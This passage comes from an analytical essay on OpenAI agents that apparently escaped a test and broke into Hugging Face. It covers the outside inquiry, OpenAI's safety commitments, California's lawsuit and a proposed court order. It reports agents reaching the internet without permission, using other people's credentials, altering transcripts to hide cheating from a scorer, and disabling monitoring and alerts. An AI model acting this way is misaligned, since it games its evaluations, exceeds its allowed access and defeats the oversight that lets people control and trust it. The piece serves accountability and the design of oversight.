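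**Apology.** In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged the facts in unusual detail and conceded that weaknesses in its handling of early warnings had contributed. But it did not apologise, as principle 22 describes. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). This described his feelings, whereas an apology would have to say what the company did wrong. Hugging Face, the victim, apologised to its own users for the disruption.

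### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI included a dated table of events and admitted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, one of the first things an investigator would want to see.

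Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July. It could redact anything that was not already public, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. It did not pay them, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

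In practice the access was better than those terms suggest. OpenAI handed over about 1,300 transcripts and invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions the report describes. METR also acknowledged a conflict, since its investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

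To hide their cheating from the scorer, agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated. The transcripts were also so long that the team had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to read them.

For a victim, the inquiry's most serious limit is its scope. The team studied how the agents behaved, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. That left OpenAI to examine why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, and it had still not finished in late August. This falls short of the independence that human rights bodies expect, because the organisation under investigation chose the questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* has since reported that METR wants such inquiries to be led or reviewed by outside experts who can run the models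 and analyse the training data.

### What OpenAI promised on 26 August

| Commitment | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Run high-risk code written by models only in isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls | Hire a team to try to get out |
| Monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools, and of the newer Astra-class models whenever they use tools | Compare the list of runs with the monitoring records |
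| Pause an activity if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a severe alert is false | Plant realistic alerts and time the response |
| Use OpenAI's own models to test its defences continuously | Ask for the faults found and the date OpenAI fixed each one |
| Train models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Give them impossible tasks that OpenAI has not seen |
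| Set clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a run | Question on-call staff chosen at random |
| Keep the largest planned training run on hold until there is more evidence that the model is aligned and the safeguards work | Inspect records of computing use |

Outsiders can test the models OpenAI sells by giving them impossible tasks. Every other check, including the same test on internal models, requires OpenAI to give outsiders access. With that access, the monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule would be the easiest to verify, because each clearly passes or fails. The promise about training would be the hardest, since a model may behave well only in situations resembling the ones it trained on.

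The 30-minute rule has two weaknesses. First, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign. If the agents' 17,600 actions had been spread evenly over four days, about 180 of them would have happened in an hour. Second, the rule covers only "the most severe alerts", and OpenAI decides which alerts qualify. On 27 June the staff knew what the agents were doing and judged it not serious enough to stop. They could make the same judgement when grading a future alert.

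OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but a weak test, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. A stronger test would use an incident the monitors' designers had never seen.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

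### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

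Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out what the state wants:

- orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance;
- $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

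The allegations remain unproven. The most damaging is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face intrusion one of "80 known incidents". If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the incidents. OpenAI may argue that the others were minor, which a court could check by reviewing the list of incidents.

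Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own documents partly support him. In May, its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and its later investigation found that agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month. But OpenAI seems to have learned about those credentials only after the attack, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been working together.

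OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. He is right that other labs have the problem. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes. But other companies' incidents don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The reply better supports suing those companies too, or adopting a rule that covers all developers.

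The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the intrusion harmed a handful of organisations and the state is mostly concerned about possible harm to critical infrastructure in future. California courts have used nuisance law ambitiously. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint in people's homes. That paint was still on the walls, though, and OpenAI could say it has since dealt with the danger. The October disclosure makes that defence harder.

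The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would be $400,000. It could also count each misleading statement separately, as a court did in the state's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in that case in 2022. Profits will be hard to calculate because the model that led the attack was never on sale. Hugging Face would not necessarily receive any of this money, since it lost time and security but paid OpenAI nothing that the state could recover. As of early December, there were no reports of a further filing or a ruling.

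### A model order

The order below could form part of a settlement between the state, OpenAI and Hugging Face. It relies on an inspector whom the court chooses and OpenAI pays. The inspector has the right to read logs, run the models, talk to staff and publish the results. The sums are illustrative.

| | What OpenAI must do | Who is responsible | Deadline | Test | If OpenAI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
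| 1 | Preserve the logs, prompts and model versions from every known incident | General counsel | 7 days | The inspector asks for 100 records at random and receives them all intact | The court presumes that a missing record would have supported the state |
| 2 | List every incident since January 2026 in which agents got past their limits | Chief executive | 30 days | The inspector searches 300 runs, half of them random and half from runs that set off alerts, and finds nothing unlisted | $1 million for each incident OpenAI knew of and left out |
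| 3 | Tell the owner of any outside system that an agent enters without permission | Head of security | 72 hours after finding out | The inspector asks the owners when they heard | $100,000 to the owner for each day of delay |
| 4 | Pay the response costs of Hugging Face and the other victims | Chief financial officer | 60 days after an itemised bill | An independent accountant confirms the costs and the payment | The victim can enforce the debt in court, with interest |
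| 5 | Publish a signed apology at the top of the July announcement | Chief executive | 30 days | It describes the harm and the decision of 27 June, and accepts responsibility for both | The inspector publishes an account at the same address |
| 6 | Monitor every run that the August commitments cover | Head of research | 30 days, then always | Each month the inspector compares computing records with monitoring records and finds no gap | OpenAI locks the model involved for 30 days |
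| 7 | Pause any activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert that staff cannot clear | Head of security | Immediately | The inspector plants 60 realistic alerts at random hours over three months, and each leads to a pause | Software must pause runs without waiting for staff |
| 8 | Have an outside team approve the test environment before measuring hacking ability with safeguards off | Head of research | Before the next such test | The team spends 30 days trying to get out and fails | No such tests until a team approves a new environment |

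The second clause matters most, because the other clauses depend on knowing what happened. Its test is still fairly weak. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, so a random sample could easily miss a rare incident. For that reason, half the sample comes from runs that set off alerts. The fine applies only to incidents that OpenAI knew about and concealed, which should ease METR's worry about discouraging disclosure.

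The apology is the clause most open to legal challenge. An American court order forcing a company to apologise would raise a constitutional free speech objection, so the clause probably needs OpenAI's agreement. Hugging Face should see the draft first, and can decline the apology if it prefers the facts alone. The payment clause needs agreement too, unless the victims bring their own claims. California has a good starting point for negotiation, because OpenAI accepted safety commitments to the state in 2025.

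Even 60 successes in a row under the 30-minute rule would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent, by the 3/n bound. One missed pause in twenty is too many when agents can do this much damage over a weekend. The order should therefore eventually move to automatic pauses, whatever the result. OpenAI says it is already building software to end a test when staff don't answer an alert.

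OpenAI could object that the last clause would delay tests that reveal how dangerous a model is. A month's delay matters when companies release models every few weeks. But the clause covers only hacking tests with safeguards off, and one approval can last until OpenAI changes the environment. Anthropic's incidents also happened during security exercises, so some delay is reasonable for these tests.

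The court should hold a public hearing on this case alone within a month of the order, since single-case hearings worked best in the Inter-American system. The research model behind the attack is already out of use, so the order has to cover the models OpenAI trains next and any company that takes them over. The order can end after two years without an unlisted incident, provided OpenAI has passed every test in the final twelve months.
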